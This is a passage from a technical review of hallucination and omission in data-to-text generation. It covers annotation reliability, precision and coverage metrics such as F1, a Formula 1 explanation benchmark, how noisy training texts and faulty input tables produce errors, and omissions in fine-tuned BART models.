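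To find out what detectors miss, Huang and Lane examined the results of GPT-5-mini with reasoning on all six tasks together. People had marked 10,066 spans, and the model's annotations overlapped with 7,542 of them (75%). GPT-5.4 then assigned a cause to each of the 2,524 missed spans:

| Cause | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Error in the human label | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
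| Fact attributed to the wrong source or entity | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

The genuine misses were mostly subtle. One kind of unsupported detail comes from treating an empty field in the record as information, for example by calling a restaurant "casual" when its ambience is unknown. Subjective language includes words like "cozy" and "popular".

The label errors amount to about 1,600 spans, or 16% of the spans that people had marked. They include facts that the source supports, acceptable paraphrases and stray fragments of longer spans. Removing them would raise the detector's recall from 75% to about 89%, but that figure is probably too high. No expert checked GPT-5.4's judgements, and it may have favoured the other OpenAI model when judging that model's disagreements with people. Huang and Lane also looked for label errors only among the missed spans. The share of label errors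 could be quite different for data-to-text generation alone, since more than half of the benchmark consists of summaries.

Still, if even half of those verdicts are right, small score differences between good detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another. A detector that correctly leaves a supported fact unmarked loses points if the human annotator wrongly marked that fact as an error.

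### What an annotation report should state

Readers need to know what is being counted. The text about Indian food counts as one faulty text, four marked spans, or three omitted values and two clear hallucinations. Span counts also depend on where annotators draw the boundaries. When GPT-5-mini marked too much in *SHAM-Bench*, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones, enough to cover several errors.

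The report should define each category, give a rule for doubtful cases and list the results by category. Written rules can raise agreement substantially. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade how much each missing fact mattered, their kappa was only 0.18. With a written grading guide, two graders reached 0.66, although the models and the facts had also changed. A total that mixes "incorrect" with "misleading" hides that people agree far more on one than on the other. The report should also count omissions separately and describe how annotators checked the record for them.

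Researchers should also report agreement separately for each error category, and say whether it is agreement on the presence of an error or only on its type. If they corrected annotations before calculating agreement, as Thomson and Reiter did, they should give the figures from before and after the correction.

When a model does the annotation, people should check its work on texts that played no part in choosing the model or writing its prompt. The sample has to be random, not limited to texts that the judge flagged. It gives the judge's precision and recall, which in turn allow a correction:

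estimated errors = flagged errors × precision / recall

If a judge flags 300 errors with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated true number of errors is 300 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 240. Each generator needs its own correction, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's, which can create or inflate a difference between them. Omissions also need a separate correction, and often a larger sample. If 5% of texts omit something, a random sample of 100 will contain about five such texts, and missing one of them would lower the judge's estimated recall from 100% to 80%.

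## Why accuracy has to be measured together with coverage

A model can lower its hallucination rate by saying less, because a claim it leaves out cannot be wrong. A study that counts only hallucinations may therefore rank a nearly empty text above one that describes the whole record with a single error.

### Precision, coverage and F1

F1 combines precision (the supported share of the text's claims) and coverage (the correctly stated share of the required content) as a harmonic mean:

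F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If the task requires all six values in The Waterman's record, three possible texts score as follows:

| Text | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is The Waterman. | 1/1 = 1.0 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The Waterman is a restaurant. | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The Waterman is a high-priced, family-friendly restaurant with a garden by the riverside, near Raja Indian Cuisine. | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/6 = 1.0 | 0.92 |

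The text with the invented garden is the only one that includes every fact in the record. It has the lowest precision but the highest F1. An ordinary average of precision and coverage would give the one-fact text 0.58, but F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value, so perfect precision cannot make up for very low coverage.

Putting fewer claims in each text also lowers the share of texts that contain a hallucination, even if each claim is as likely to be wrong as before.

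An F1 score doesn't show whether precision or coverage is low. A precision of 1.0 with a coverage of 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.67, and so does a precision of 0.5 with a coverage of 1.0. A patient summary that omits half the record has a different problem from one in which half the claims are false, so studies should report precision and coverage as well as F1.

### Models that invented less and said less

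Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared several small recurrent networks on WikiBio, whose reference texts often contain facts that are not in the tables. For one network, they deleted the words that an automatic labelling method marked as unsupported from the reference texts before training. They also built a "multi-branch" network with separate components for supported content, unsupported content and fluency, and adjustable weights for mixing them. Human raters then judged some of the outputs:

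| Network | Words labelled as hallucinated | Mean length in words | Texts rated factual | Table cells covered per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.20% | 13.8 | – | – |
| Standard, filtered reference texts | 0.74% | 12.0 | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Multi-branch | 1.43% | 14.6 | 76.6% | 4.46 |
| Hierarchical | 10.10% | 16.8 | 55.0% | 4.45 |

The network trained on filtered reference texts hallucinated least but also covered the least. Given a record with a birth date and three occupations, it wrote only "wayne r. dynes is a professor." The same labelling method was used to filter its training texts and to measure hallucination rates, which favours this network, but human raters also found it the most factual of the three they judged.

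Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT to score ten combinations of weights for the multi-branch network. The setting with the highest precision, 85%, gave no weight to supported content. Its recall was 1% and its BLEU score was 0.3, so the output was practically useless.

Higher accuracy does not always come with lower coverage. In a test on ToTTo with noisy training sentences, the multi-branch network covered 3.6 cells per text and raters found 56% of its texts fully factual, compared with 2.7 cells and 50% for the filtered network. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 texts, in which the difference in factuality would be two texts. *Sticking to the Facts* (2019) tested a decoding method designed to keep a model close to its source. Two of the method's three components raised PARENT precision but lowered recall, while the third raised both.

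In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Controlling Hallucination while Generating Text from Structured Data*, Anders (2021) set out to reduce hallucination but found little of it. Human judges assessed 114 texts that a fine-tuned T5 model had written from WebNLG records. The published percentages imply that 85 were fluent and that 42 of those were unfaithful. Only four of the 42 contained a hallucination, while the vast majority omitted part of the record.

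Anders suggests that language models may lie on a scale of loquacity, from generating too much content to generating too little, with this T5 model near the low end. Nobody has done the obvious test, which is to compare it with the GPT-2 system of Harkous and colleagues. Anders wanted to use that system as a baseline but could not run it because files were missing from the published code. Harkous and colleagues asked crowd workers only whether each text was accurate, so their figure of 84% for WebNLG does not show whether GPT-2 tended to invent content or omit it.

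Some recent studies still measure one side only, as Merimi and colleagues did in October 2026 when they left coverage to future work.

### Rewards for accuracy alone

Research on long answers to open questions has found the same incentive. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), a model wrote biographies of different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longest biographies contain almost five times as many supported claims as the shortest, yet they rank last on precision.

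Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward, can raise accuracy by teaching the model to say less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to make fewer errors often learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and also increased the number of supported claims. However, the new answers won only 43.5% of head-to-head comparisons, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail raised precision and the number of claims further, but the win rate fell to 36.9% as the model added true but general statements. Counting true statements is therefore a poor substitute for measuring coverage, which requires a list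 of what the text should contain.

### A complete list of facts for Formula 1

Structured data can supply such a list. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Juan Santillana built a benchmark of 7,253 instances from the public timing data of 150 Formula 1 races between 2018 and 2025. Each instance gives a model data about a race or a decision in it, and asks for an explanation in English, Spanish or Portuguese. One such decision is the undercut, where a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on fresh ones. Fixed rules derive the facts that a good explanation should state. For an undercut, these are the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

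The scoring has three steps:

1. A language model extracts claims of eight types from the explanation, such as a pit lap, a tyre change or a finishing position.
2. A program compares each claim with the data and labels it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
3. Precision is the share of claims with the label "supported". Coverage is the share of the listed facts that the text states in a supported claim.

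In one explanation by GPT-5.4-mini, the data supported six of eight claims, for a precision of 0.75. One claim contradicted the data by stating that a driver's move had failed when it had worked.

Santillana tested five large models, without fine-tuning, on a sample of 207 instances from the 2025 season. In English, a content filter blocked 71 of the inputs for Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the other two languages allow a fairer comparison:

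| Model | Precision (Spanish) | Coverage (Spanish) | F1 (Spanish) | Precision (Portuguese) | Coverage (Portuguese) | F1 (Portuguese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.901 | 0.710 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.867 | 0.499 | 0.634 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.863 | 0.473 | 0.611 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.451 | 0.588 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
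| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.841 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

Santillana's main example is Grok 4.3 in Portuguese, which had the highest precision but covered only 46% of the facts and came last on F1. This example is weaker than it sounds, because Grok led on precision by only 0.001 and all five F1 scores were within 0.04 of one another. In Spanish and English, Grok came first on both precision and F1.

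DeepSeek-V3.2 is better evidence because it had the lowest precision in Spanish but the second-highest F1, since it covered 72% of the facts. In English, it also ranked last on precision and second on F1. Precision alone also understates how much the models differ. In Spanish, it varied by only 0.06 between models, while coverage varied by 0.27.

The benchmark also includes open-ended race summaries, where the problem was the reverse. DeepSeek's summaries contained many claims that the data could not confirm. Their precision was 0.49 and their coverage 0.42.

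Coverage might have been low only because the normal prompt told the models to explain the decision using the data and did not mention completeness. Santillana therefore repeated the English test with a prompt that asked for every fact the data supported. Mean coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, mostly because Grok's coverage dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the mean fell only from about 0.55 to 0.52, and two of the five models improved by about 0.1. Mean precision rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87.

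It would be strange if asking a model for every fact made it state only a third as many, and a scoring fault could explain the drop. Santillana reports that when the extraction service reaches its rate limit, failed extractions can be counted as zero coverage. This error reversed a ranking until a second scoring run corrected it. Such failures lower coverage but need not affect precision, which matches Grok's figures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better prompts cannot raise coverage.

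### Checks on the scores and a test on weather data

Santillana first checked the scoring on texts with known errors. A template program that stated only true facts had a precision of 1.0, and a version with inserted errors had 0.59. The extractor was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured GPT-5.5, so Santillana rescored the same explanations with two other extractors. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the five systems in the same order, and its scores for individual texts correlated at 0.82 with the original scores. A simple pattern-matching program for English agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.80 for the ranking and 0.50 for individual texts.

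No human checked the scores, and they vary within the study. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in the comparison with the pattern-matching program, with a precision of 0.90, but third in the main results, with 0.82. A lead of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful when one model's score varies by 0.08.

The extractor also ignores any claim outside its eight types. One model named a protected teammate as "Verstappen" and described an effect on the championship. Neither detail was in its input, yet its precision was perfect. The benchmark therefore cannot detect every invention, even though it has a complete list of the facts it requires.

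The second test used US weather records with values for temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. The same five models wrote forecasts from 150 records per language. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision (0.86) but the highest F1 (also 0.86), because it covered 85% of the facts while the others covered about half. In Spanish, it also ranked last on precision and first on F1. In Portuguese, it ranked last on both. Ranking by precision can therefore agree with ranking by F1, but checking whether it does requires measuring coverage.

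### A fine-tuned model with nearly perfect scores

Santillana also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using LoRA. Its English scores on the 2025 season were:

| Version | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.825 | 0.666 | 0.737 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.982 |

The fine-tuned model beat all five large models, whose best F1 in English was 0.858. But its training texts came from a program that puts the key facts into fixed templates, and the model learned to reproduce those templates. The test season was new, but the kinds of decision and the facts to state were the same as in training, so a developer who already has the program gains little from the model.

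The result suggests that a small model can learn to state nearly everything in a record when its training texts do so consistently. It gives little evidence about records with new attributes, or about models that learn from varied and sometimes incomplete human texts. Even before fine-tuning, the small model had a higher F1 in English than GPT-5.5 (0.737 against 0.654). F1 on this benchmark measures how accurately and fully a text states a short list of facts, so these scores are not a general ranking of the models.

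### When leaving things out is good writing

A writer can be right to leave facts out. In the study by González-Corbelle and colleagues, for example, human meteorologists mentioned only a few sky conditions per forecast. Measuring coverage against the whole record would penalise such choices.

A complete list resolves this objection if the task requires every item on it. WebNLG and ViGGO do require every item, so a missing value there is an error however well the sentence reads. The Formula 1 benchmark is less clear-cut. Its rules determine which facts matter, but the normal prompt did not tell the models which facts those were. An explanation of an undercut could reasonably leave out the exact time gained, so low coverage on this benchmark is not always a fault.

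For tasks without a fixed selection, the measure can give some facts more weight than others. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, did this for long answers to open questions. They extracted a list of facts from retrieved web pages or other sources, and a language model rated each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings give each fact an importance:

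importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

The constants α and β set the balance between the ratings. Weighted coverage is then:

weighted coverage = (total importance of the facts stated) / (total importance of all listed facts)

Suppose The Waterman's name and type have an importance of 1 each, its price range and area 0.5 each, and the other two values 0.25 each, for a total of 3.5. A text that omits only the last two values has a weighted coverage of 3/3.5 = 0.86. A text that omits only the name and type has a weighted coverage of 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. Both state four of the six values, so their ordinary coverage is 4/6 = 0.67.

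Jafari and colleagues found that six models, the newest from 2025, covered the important facts better than they covered the full list of facts. Some of the omissions that lower a model's ordinary coverage score are therefore minor details. However, the importance weights still depend on a language model's ratings, and a list drawn from retrieved pages is incomplete, so true claims can count as unsupported. In data-to-text generation, the input record solves the problem of the incomplete list, but the weights still depend on a model's ratings.

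Their results also show that high coverage does not require long-winded answers. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per listed fact and covered 44% of the facts, with 29% precision. GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per fact and covered 43%, with 39% precision.

### Feeding back wrong and missing facts

A complete list can also help a model correct its own text. In the correction loop in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, the model writes an explanation and a program checks it against the data. The program then sends back the contradicted claims to fix and the missing facts to add. The model revises its text, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds.

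The list of missing facts matters because, if a checker reports only errors, a model can pass the check by deleting the false claims. The earlier draft was "The Waterman is a cheap, family-friendly restaurant with a garden, near Raja Indian Cuisine." Its precision and coverage are both 4/6, or 0.67. Deleting "cheap" and "with a garden" raises precision to 1.0 but leaves coverage at 0.67. If the feedback also lists the high price range and the riverside area as missing, the model can add them and reach 1.0 on both.

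However, Santillana's loop would miss the claim about the garden, because the program sends back only claims that the record contradicts. To remove extrinsic hallucinations, a developer would have to send back unsupported claims as well.

The loop raised the precision of GPT-5.4-mini's English explanations from 0.640 to 0.881. Santillana states that it improves coverage too, but gives no figure. The gain may be inflated, because the pattern-matching program that provided the feedback also scored the result. The uncorrected explanations already had a precision of 0.82 when scored with the language-model extractor, so part of the improvement may come from wording that the patterns match more easily.

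## How training texts and faulty inputs teach models to add content

Fine-tuned models add unsupported content partly because their training texts contain it. The training objective rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, including details that are not in the record. A model can also get a fact wrong when the input record omits or jumbles it.

### A toy corpus with an invented attribute

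Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records like this one, none of which mentions families:

`name[The Waterman], type[restaurant], area[riverside]`

In 700 pairs, the reference text has the form "The Waterman is a restaurant by the river". In the other 300, the writer added an unsupported word: "The Waterman is a family-friendly restaurant by the river". Nothing in the records separates the two groups, so the best the model can do is give "family-friendly" the same probability q in every case. The average loss at that word is:

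loss = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.3, where its derivative, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero and the loss is 0.61. A more accurate model that gave the word a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards adding the word as often as the writers did.

Whether the word then appears in the output depends on the decoding strategy. It also depends on how varied the accurate texts are. In a second version of the corpus, 30% of the texts still add "family-friendly", but the accurate ones continue after "is a" with "restaurant" (28% of all texts), "riverside" (22%) or "venue" (20%). After "family-friendly", the same three words follow in the same proportions. If the model learns these probabilities exactly, the share of outputs with the invented attribute is:

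| Decoding strategy | One accurate wording | Three accurate wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Beam search | 0% | 0% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 30% | 30% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 30% | 52% |
| Nucleus sampling, total of 0.9 | 30% | 30% |

Greedy decoding goes from never adding "family-friendly" to always adding it, although 70% of the writers left it out. The word is now the most probable single choice because the accurate alternatives split the remaining probability. Beam search avoids the mistake by comparing complete texts. The best accurate text has a probability of 0.28, and the best text with the invented attribute has 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Top-k sampling keeps only "family-friendly" and "restaurant", so the probability of the invented word rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52.

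The overall rate can also be modest even when the rate for some records is high. Suppose half of the records describe coffee shops, and writers add "family-friendly" to 60% of the texts about them and to no others. The overall rate is only 30%, but greedy decoding and beam search could both add the phrase to every text about a coffee shop.

The model may also learn to add a type of detail rather than a particular fact. If many training texts about films name an actor who is not in the record, the model learns that an actor's name usually comes next and generates one even when the record doesn't supply it. This would explain the wrong actors' names in the ToTTo example from Merimi and colleagues.

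### Unsupported content in WikiBio

Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of WikiBio's reference texts contain content their tables don't support. This figure is approximate because agreement between the three workers was only 0.30 by Fleiss' kappa. The workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader can infer from a table. The other 38% of texts tend to omit much of the table, so they are not ideal for training either.

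Models can still do better than their training texts. When workers compared pairs of texts, they preferred those from one type of network trained on WikiBio to the human-written references. On a scale calculated from these preferences, the network's texts scored 0.40 and the references 0.20. The toy corpus suggests this is partly because a search for the most probable text drops details that only a minority of writers would add. However, the workers did not judge accuracy alone.

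### Retraining on corrected records

If unsupported content in the training texts causes hallucinations, correcting the data should reduce them. Dušek and colleagues tested this with their corrected version of E2E, in which a script changed the records to fit the texts. The script measured a slot error rate of 17.7% in the original training pairs.

They trained TGen on each version of the data. On the original test set, correcting the training data lowered the plain network's slot error rate from 15.9% to 1.0%, while re-ranking with a classifier alone lowered it to 4.3%. The two together lowered it to 0.1%, and BLEU hardly changed (66.4 before the correction and 66.2 after).

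However, nearly all of the improvement was in omissions. The plain network's additions actually rose, from 0.06% to 0.20% of values. Dušek and colleagues therefore also trained it on data in which they had corrected only the additions or only the omissions. These are the results on the corrected test set, as percentages of the values in the records:

| Correction to the training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Slot error rate |
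|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 9.81 | 0.15 | 10.31 |
| Additions only | 0.02 | 11.58 | 0.02 | 11.62 |
| Omissions only | 0.43 | 2.84 | 0.26 | 3.52 |
| Both | 0.17 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 1.72 |

Correcting the additions in the training texts nearly eliminated added values in the output but did not reduce missing ones, and correcting the omissions did the reverse. This is good evidence that models learn both kinds of error from their training texts. The manual check of TGen with the classifier, which covered 100 texts per condition, supports the result for omissions. It found 22 missing values after training on the original data, 23 with only the additions corrected, 1 with only the omissions corrected, and none with both corrected. It found no added values in any condition, so the evidence on hallucinations comes only from the script's count of a rare error.

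Additions were rare in TGen's output even without correction, although the E2E team's manual check had found them in 18% of reference texts. TGen uses beam search, which looks for the most probable text, and writers probably added many different details, each too uncommon to appear there.

The correction also made the training data more varied, raising the number of distinct records from 4,862 to 8,362. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy mattered more, because the improvement held on both test sets, but they did not vary accuracy and variety separately. Clean data helped SC-LSTM little. This recurrent network has a built-in mechanism for deciding which values to express next, and its slot error rate on the original test set fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%. The researchers suspect it relies too heavily on placeholders for names and other values, a problem that better training texts would not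 solve.

### Labelling noisy examples instead of removing them

Correcting records works for E2E because its attributes come from a short list. For WikiBio, the simplest alternative is to discard the bad pairs. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, instead kept every pair and gave the model a score for how noisy each one was. She tried two such scores.

One score is the share of the words in the reference text that do not occur in the record. The other compares two networks with the same design:

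1. Train one network on records and texts, and the other on the texts alone.
2. Run both over a reference text and note the probability that each gives to every actual token.
3. Mark a token as unsupported if the network with the record predicted a different token and the text-only network gave the actual one a higher probability.
4. Divide the number of marked tokens by the length of the text.

Suppose the text calls someone "a French writer" and the record gives the profession but not the nationality. After "a", the network with the record gives "writer" a high probability and "French" almost none. The text-only network spreads its probability over many words, so it gives "French" slightly more than the other network does, and the method marks the word.

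Filippova sorted the pairs by score into five equal groups and started each record with a tag for its group. In the toy corpus, accurate pairs would have one tag and pairs with "family-friendly" another. The model could then learn a probability of 0 for "family-friendly" in records with the first tag and 1 in records with the second, instead of 0.3 everywhere. In use, every record gets the tag for the cleanest group.

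Human raters judged outputs for 200 records, with three ratings for each:

| Training | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from the two networks | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

Both kinds of tag made the texts much more faithful. The tags from the two networks did so without lowering coverage, although PARENT recall for the version that used them fell slightly, from 42.0 to 40.3. About a fifth of the tagged models' texts were still not even mostly faithful.

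Discarding the noisy pairs worked badly. A network trained on only the cleanest 20% of pairs, as measured by word overlap, had almost the same PARENT precision as one trained on everything (76.3 against 75.9), but its recall was only 37.7. The experiment does not separate the effect of cleaner texts from the effect of fewer texts. Dhingra and colleagues found that fully supported references omit a lot, which suggests that the selection itself also contributed to the low recall. Later work on WikiBio applied the same idea to individual words, as in the multi-branch network of the previous section.

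### Word overlap as a measure of divergence

Mahapatra and Garain measure source-reference divergence with a similar formula. If U(s) is the set of distinct words in the flattened record and U(r) the set of distinct words in the reference text, then:

divergence = 1 − |U(s) ∩ U(r)| / |U(s) ∪ U(r)|

The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. This formula divides by the number of words that appear in either set, so content that the text leaves out also raises the score. Filippova's overlap score divides by the number of words in the text alone, so it ignores omissions.

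Neither formula recognises a paraphrase. Take the record `name[The Waterman], price range[high], area[riverside]`, which has eight distinct words, and two possible reference texts:

| Reference text | Shared words | Words in either | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Waterman is an expensive place by the river | 2 | 14 | 0.86 |
| The Waterman has a garden in the riverside area and a high price range | 7 | 13 | 0.46 |

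The first text is accurate and complete but scores far worse than the second, which mentions a garden that is not in the record. A developer who filtered training data by this measure would tend to discard natural writing and keep texts that repeat the record's wording. Filippova gives a real example from WikiBio, a text that describes Ozren Nedoklan as a "footballer and manager". Its overlap-based hallucination score is high because the table does not list an occupation. Its score on her two-network measure is zero because the names of his clubs and his years as a manager make both words predictable.

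Mahapatra and Garain used their formula to sort test pairs from E2E, WikiTableText and DART into groups with low, medium and high divergence. All six models did worse on the high group by every measure they used. This is weak evidence that divergence causes errors. BLEU falls even for a perfect output if the reference adds something no model could be expected to predict, such as "fun game" in one WikiTableText reference, which is not in the record. BARTScore, which compares the output with the record, fell too, but records whose descriptions need more paraphrase may be harder to put into words. The experiment also varied divergence in the test pairs, not in the training data.

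### Errors on ToTTo, where people revised the texts

Parikh and colleagues tried to prevent divergence in ToTTo by having annotators revise Wikipedia sentences until they were faithful to the table. If unsupported reference texts were the main cause of errors, models trained on ToTTo should make few. In *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2022) examined this by manually annotating 3,016 sentences about politics, 754 from each of four fine-tuned T5 models with 60 to 770 million parameters.

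Between 46% and 51% of each model's sentences had no errors, and 29% to 32% had only omissions. Another 5% to 6% had faulty inputs, which the researchers set aside. The remaining 13% to 18% had 528 errors between them, in eight categories:

| Category | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "longest-lived" for Japan's shortest-lived prime minister | 233 |
| Non-English character | "Sanj" for "Sanjō" | 80 |
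| Name | "MHA" for a member of the House of Representatives | 71 |
| Number | A party wins "58,860 of the 164 seats" | 39 |
| Date | 1932 for 1922 | 36 |
| Other | Grammar, punctuation or garbled abbreviations | 33 |
| Context | A sentence that misleads the reader | 26 |
| Not checkable | Details that are not in the input | 10 |

Only 2% of the errors were details that nobody could check against the input. This fits the divergence account, because the annotators had removed much of this content from the training texts, but a comparison with WikiBio would also have to allow for different models and topics. Wrong words made up 44% of the errors, and many of them gave the wrong relation between correct names, such as "defeated" for "lost to". Extra details in the training texts do not explain such errors. Characters went missing because T5's tokeniser cannot represent them.

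### Correcting the input

Many of the wrong relations came from tables that were hard to interpret. In a follow-up, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, fine-tuned T5-base and T5-large on ToTTo and traced their errors to faults in the highlighted cells. Common faults were:

- **Several values in one cell.** A table on the 2014 US Senate elections put every candidate's name, party and share of the vote in a single cell. T5-base wrote that Dan Sullivan won in Alaska by "45.8% to 3.7%", which are the shares of the candidates who came second and third.
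- **Missing cells.** The highlighted cells for a referendum in Minnesota gave the percentages but not which side had received them. T5-base wrote that voters had approved the measure, when they had rejected it.
- **Unclear headers.** A column headed only "±" showed the change in seats since the previous election.
- **Lists of candidates.** Models tended to name the first candidate in the list, or the one in the page title, as the winner.

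The researchers corrected the inputs by hand, for example by giving each candidate a separate row, and ran the same models again without retraining them. They did this for 210 outputs with errors, 124 from T5-base and 86 from T5-large:

| Category | T5-base before | T5-base after | T5-large before | T5-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 62 | 20 | 31 | 12 |
| Name | 13 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Context | 13 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
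| Number | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Date | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-English character | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 134 | 51 | 95 | 41 |

The totals fell by 62% and 57%. Excluding errors with non-English characters, which no change to the table could fix, both totals fell by 73%. In T5-base's output, Sullivan now won with 48.0% and voters defeated the Minnesota measure.

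These percentages probably overstate the benefit for ordinary use. The researchers tested these corrections only on inputs that had already produced errors, so the changes had more room to help than to harm. One researcher annotated most of the outputs. On a sample of 60, agreement between three annotators was 0.62.

Some of the improvement also came with a loss of coverage. In a subset of 40 difficult cases, the number of T5-base texts with omissions but no factual errors rose from 0 to 6, while the number with neither problem rose from 0 to 12. For T5-large, these numbers rose from 3 to 8 and from 3 to 16.

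Some errors remained after the correction. Joseph Haslet lost two elections for governor, but the models still wrote that he had won both. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the T5 models learned such patterns during fine-tuning, but they could not test this because they had not corrected the training tables.

They also ran the 40 cases through two Llama 2 models without fine-tuning. With the corrected tables, errors fell from 50 to 24 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45 to 11 for the 13-billion one. Part of this drop may be due to the prompts, since one prompt for the corrected tables told the model to find the winner by comparing votes, and the general prompt for the original tables did not. Additions stayed at 5 for the smaller model and fell only from 7 to 5 for the larger one. Neither model had been fine-tuned on ToTTo's reference texts, so the additions must have another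 source, most likely what the models learned in pre-training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* examines what happens when such knowledge conflicts with the record.

### What better training texts can achieve

Research on filtering has continued, but little of it isolates the effect of text quality. *Open Domain Question Answering with A Unified Knowledge Interface* (2021) converted tables into text so that a question-answering system could search them. When the tables were long, filtering the training pairs made the text more likely to contain the answers.

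Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on each of three datasets and tested it on five other domains. WebNLG, whose texts people had written and checked, gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage. Training on E2E led to much lower coverage. KELM-Q1, a filtered dataset with automatically built reference texts, led to more errors and lower coverage in most domains. This suggests that filtering does not fully make up for poor texts, but the datasets also differ in topic and kinds of record.

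*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models hallucinated less in long answers after training on model-written texts that they themselves had rated as true than after training on verified facts. Training on verified facts that a model has not already learned may encourage it to make unsupported claims. This risk may matter less in data-to-text generation, where the record supplies the facts, but it applies directly when reference texts include details from outside the record.

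Models fine-tuned on checked reference texts can still add content. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language models wrote a rule-based program for verbalising triples. On all four test sets, a Llama 3.3 judge found more additions in the texts of a BART model fine-tuned on WebNLG than in the program's texts.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar records are part of the reason. After fine-tuning on WebNLG, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.70 uncheckable claims per text across the five domains, compared with 0.53 with prompting alone. The whole increase came from weather forecasts, where the average rose from 0.50 to 2.42. In the other four domains, it halved, from about 0.54 to 0.27. The weather records are about a hundred times as long as a typical WebNLG record, but length cannot be the only factor. Fine-tuning Gemma3-1B on WebNLG raised its uncheckable claims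 about ice hockey from 0.34 to 1.14 per text and lowered those about mobile phones from 2.64 to 0.75. The phone records are almost four times as long as the ice hockey records.

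## Why models leave out content they were given

Incomplete reference texts teach models to omit values, as the corrections to E2E showed. Incomplete texts cannot be the only cause, because models also omit values after training on WebNLG, where crowd workers checked that each text covered every triple. Faille and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BART and T5 on WebNLG, identified what the models left out, and looked for the cause inside the models.

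### How often BART omitted something

Most of the experiments used BART-large, which has 400 million parameters. Faille and colleagues gave it records from WebNLG and KELM, along with up to six copies of each record that listed the same triples in a different order. They kept every distinct text. Annotators then checked texts in which an automatic detector had found a possible omission:

| WebNLG records | Texts generated | Texts flagged and checked | Omission confirmed | Share of checked texts | Share of all texts |
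|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35,373 | 5,526 | 1,285 | 23% | At least 3.6% |
| Development | 4,534 | 661 | 170 | 26% | At least 3.7% |
| Test | 6,367 | 3,440 | 2,146 | 62% | At least 34% |

The study reports omissions as a share of the checked texts, which overstates the omission rate because the detector selected those texts because they looked faulty. The last column divides the confirmed cases by all generated texts, and its figures are minimums because the detector misses some omissions. For KELM, only 3,259 of the 23,533 flagged texts were checked, and 81% of those had confirmed omissions. If the other flagged texts had omissions at the same rate, about 75% of all KELM texts omitted something.

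The rates count each distinct text once, so a record whose text changed with the order of its triples counts several times. This probably raises the test rate, because the detector flagged 54% of the test texts with the reordered copies included and 47% without them. The BART model was also fairly weak, with a BLEU score of 31 on the test set.

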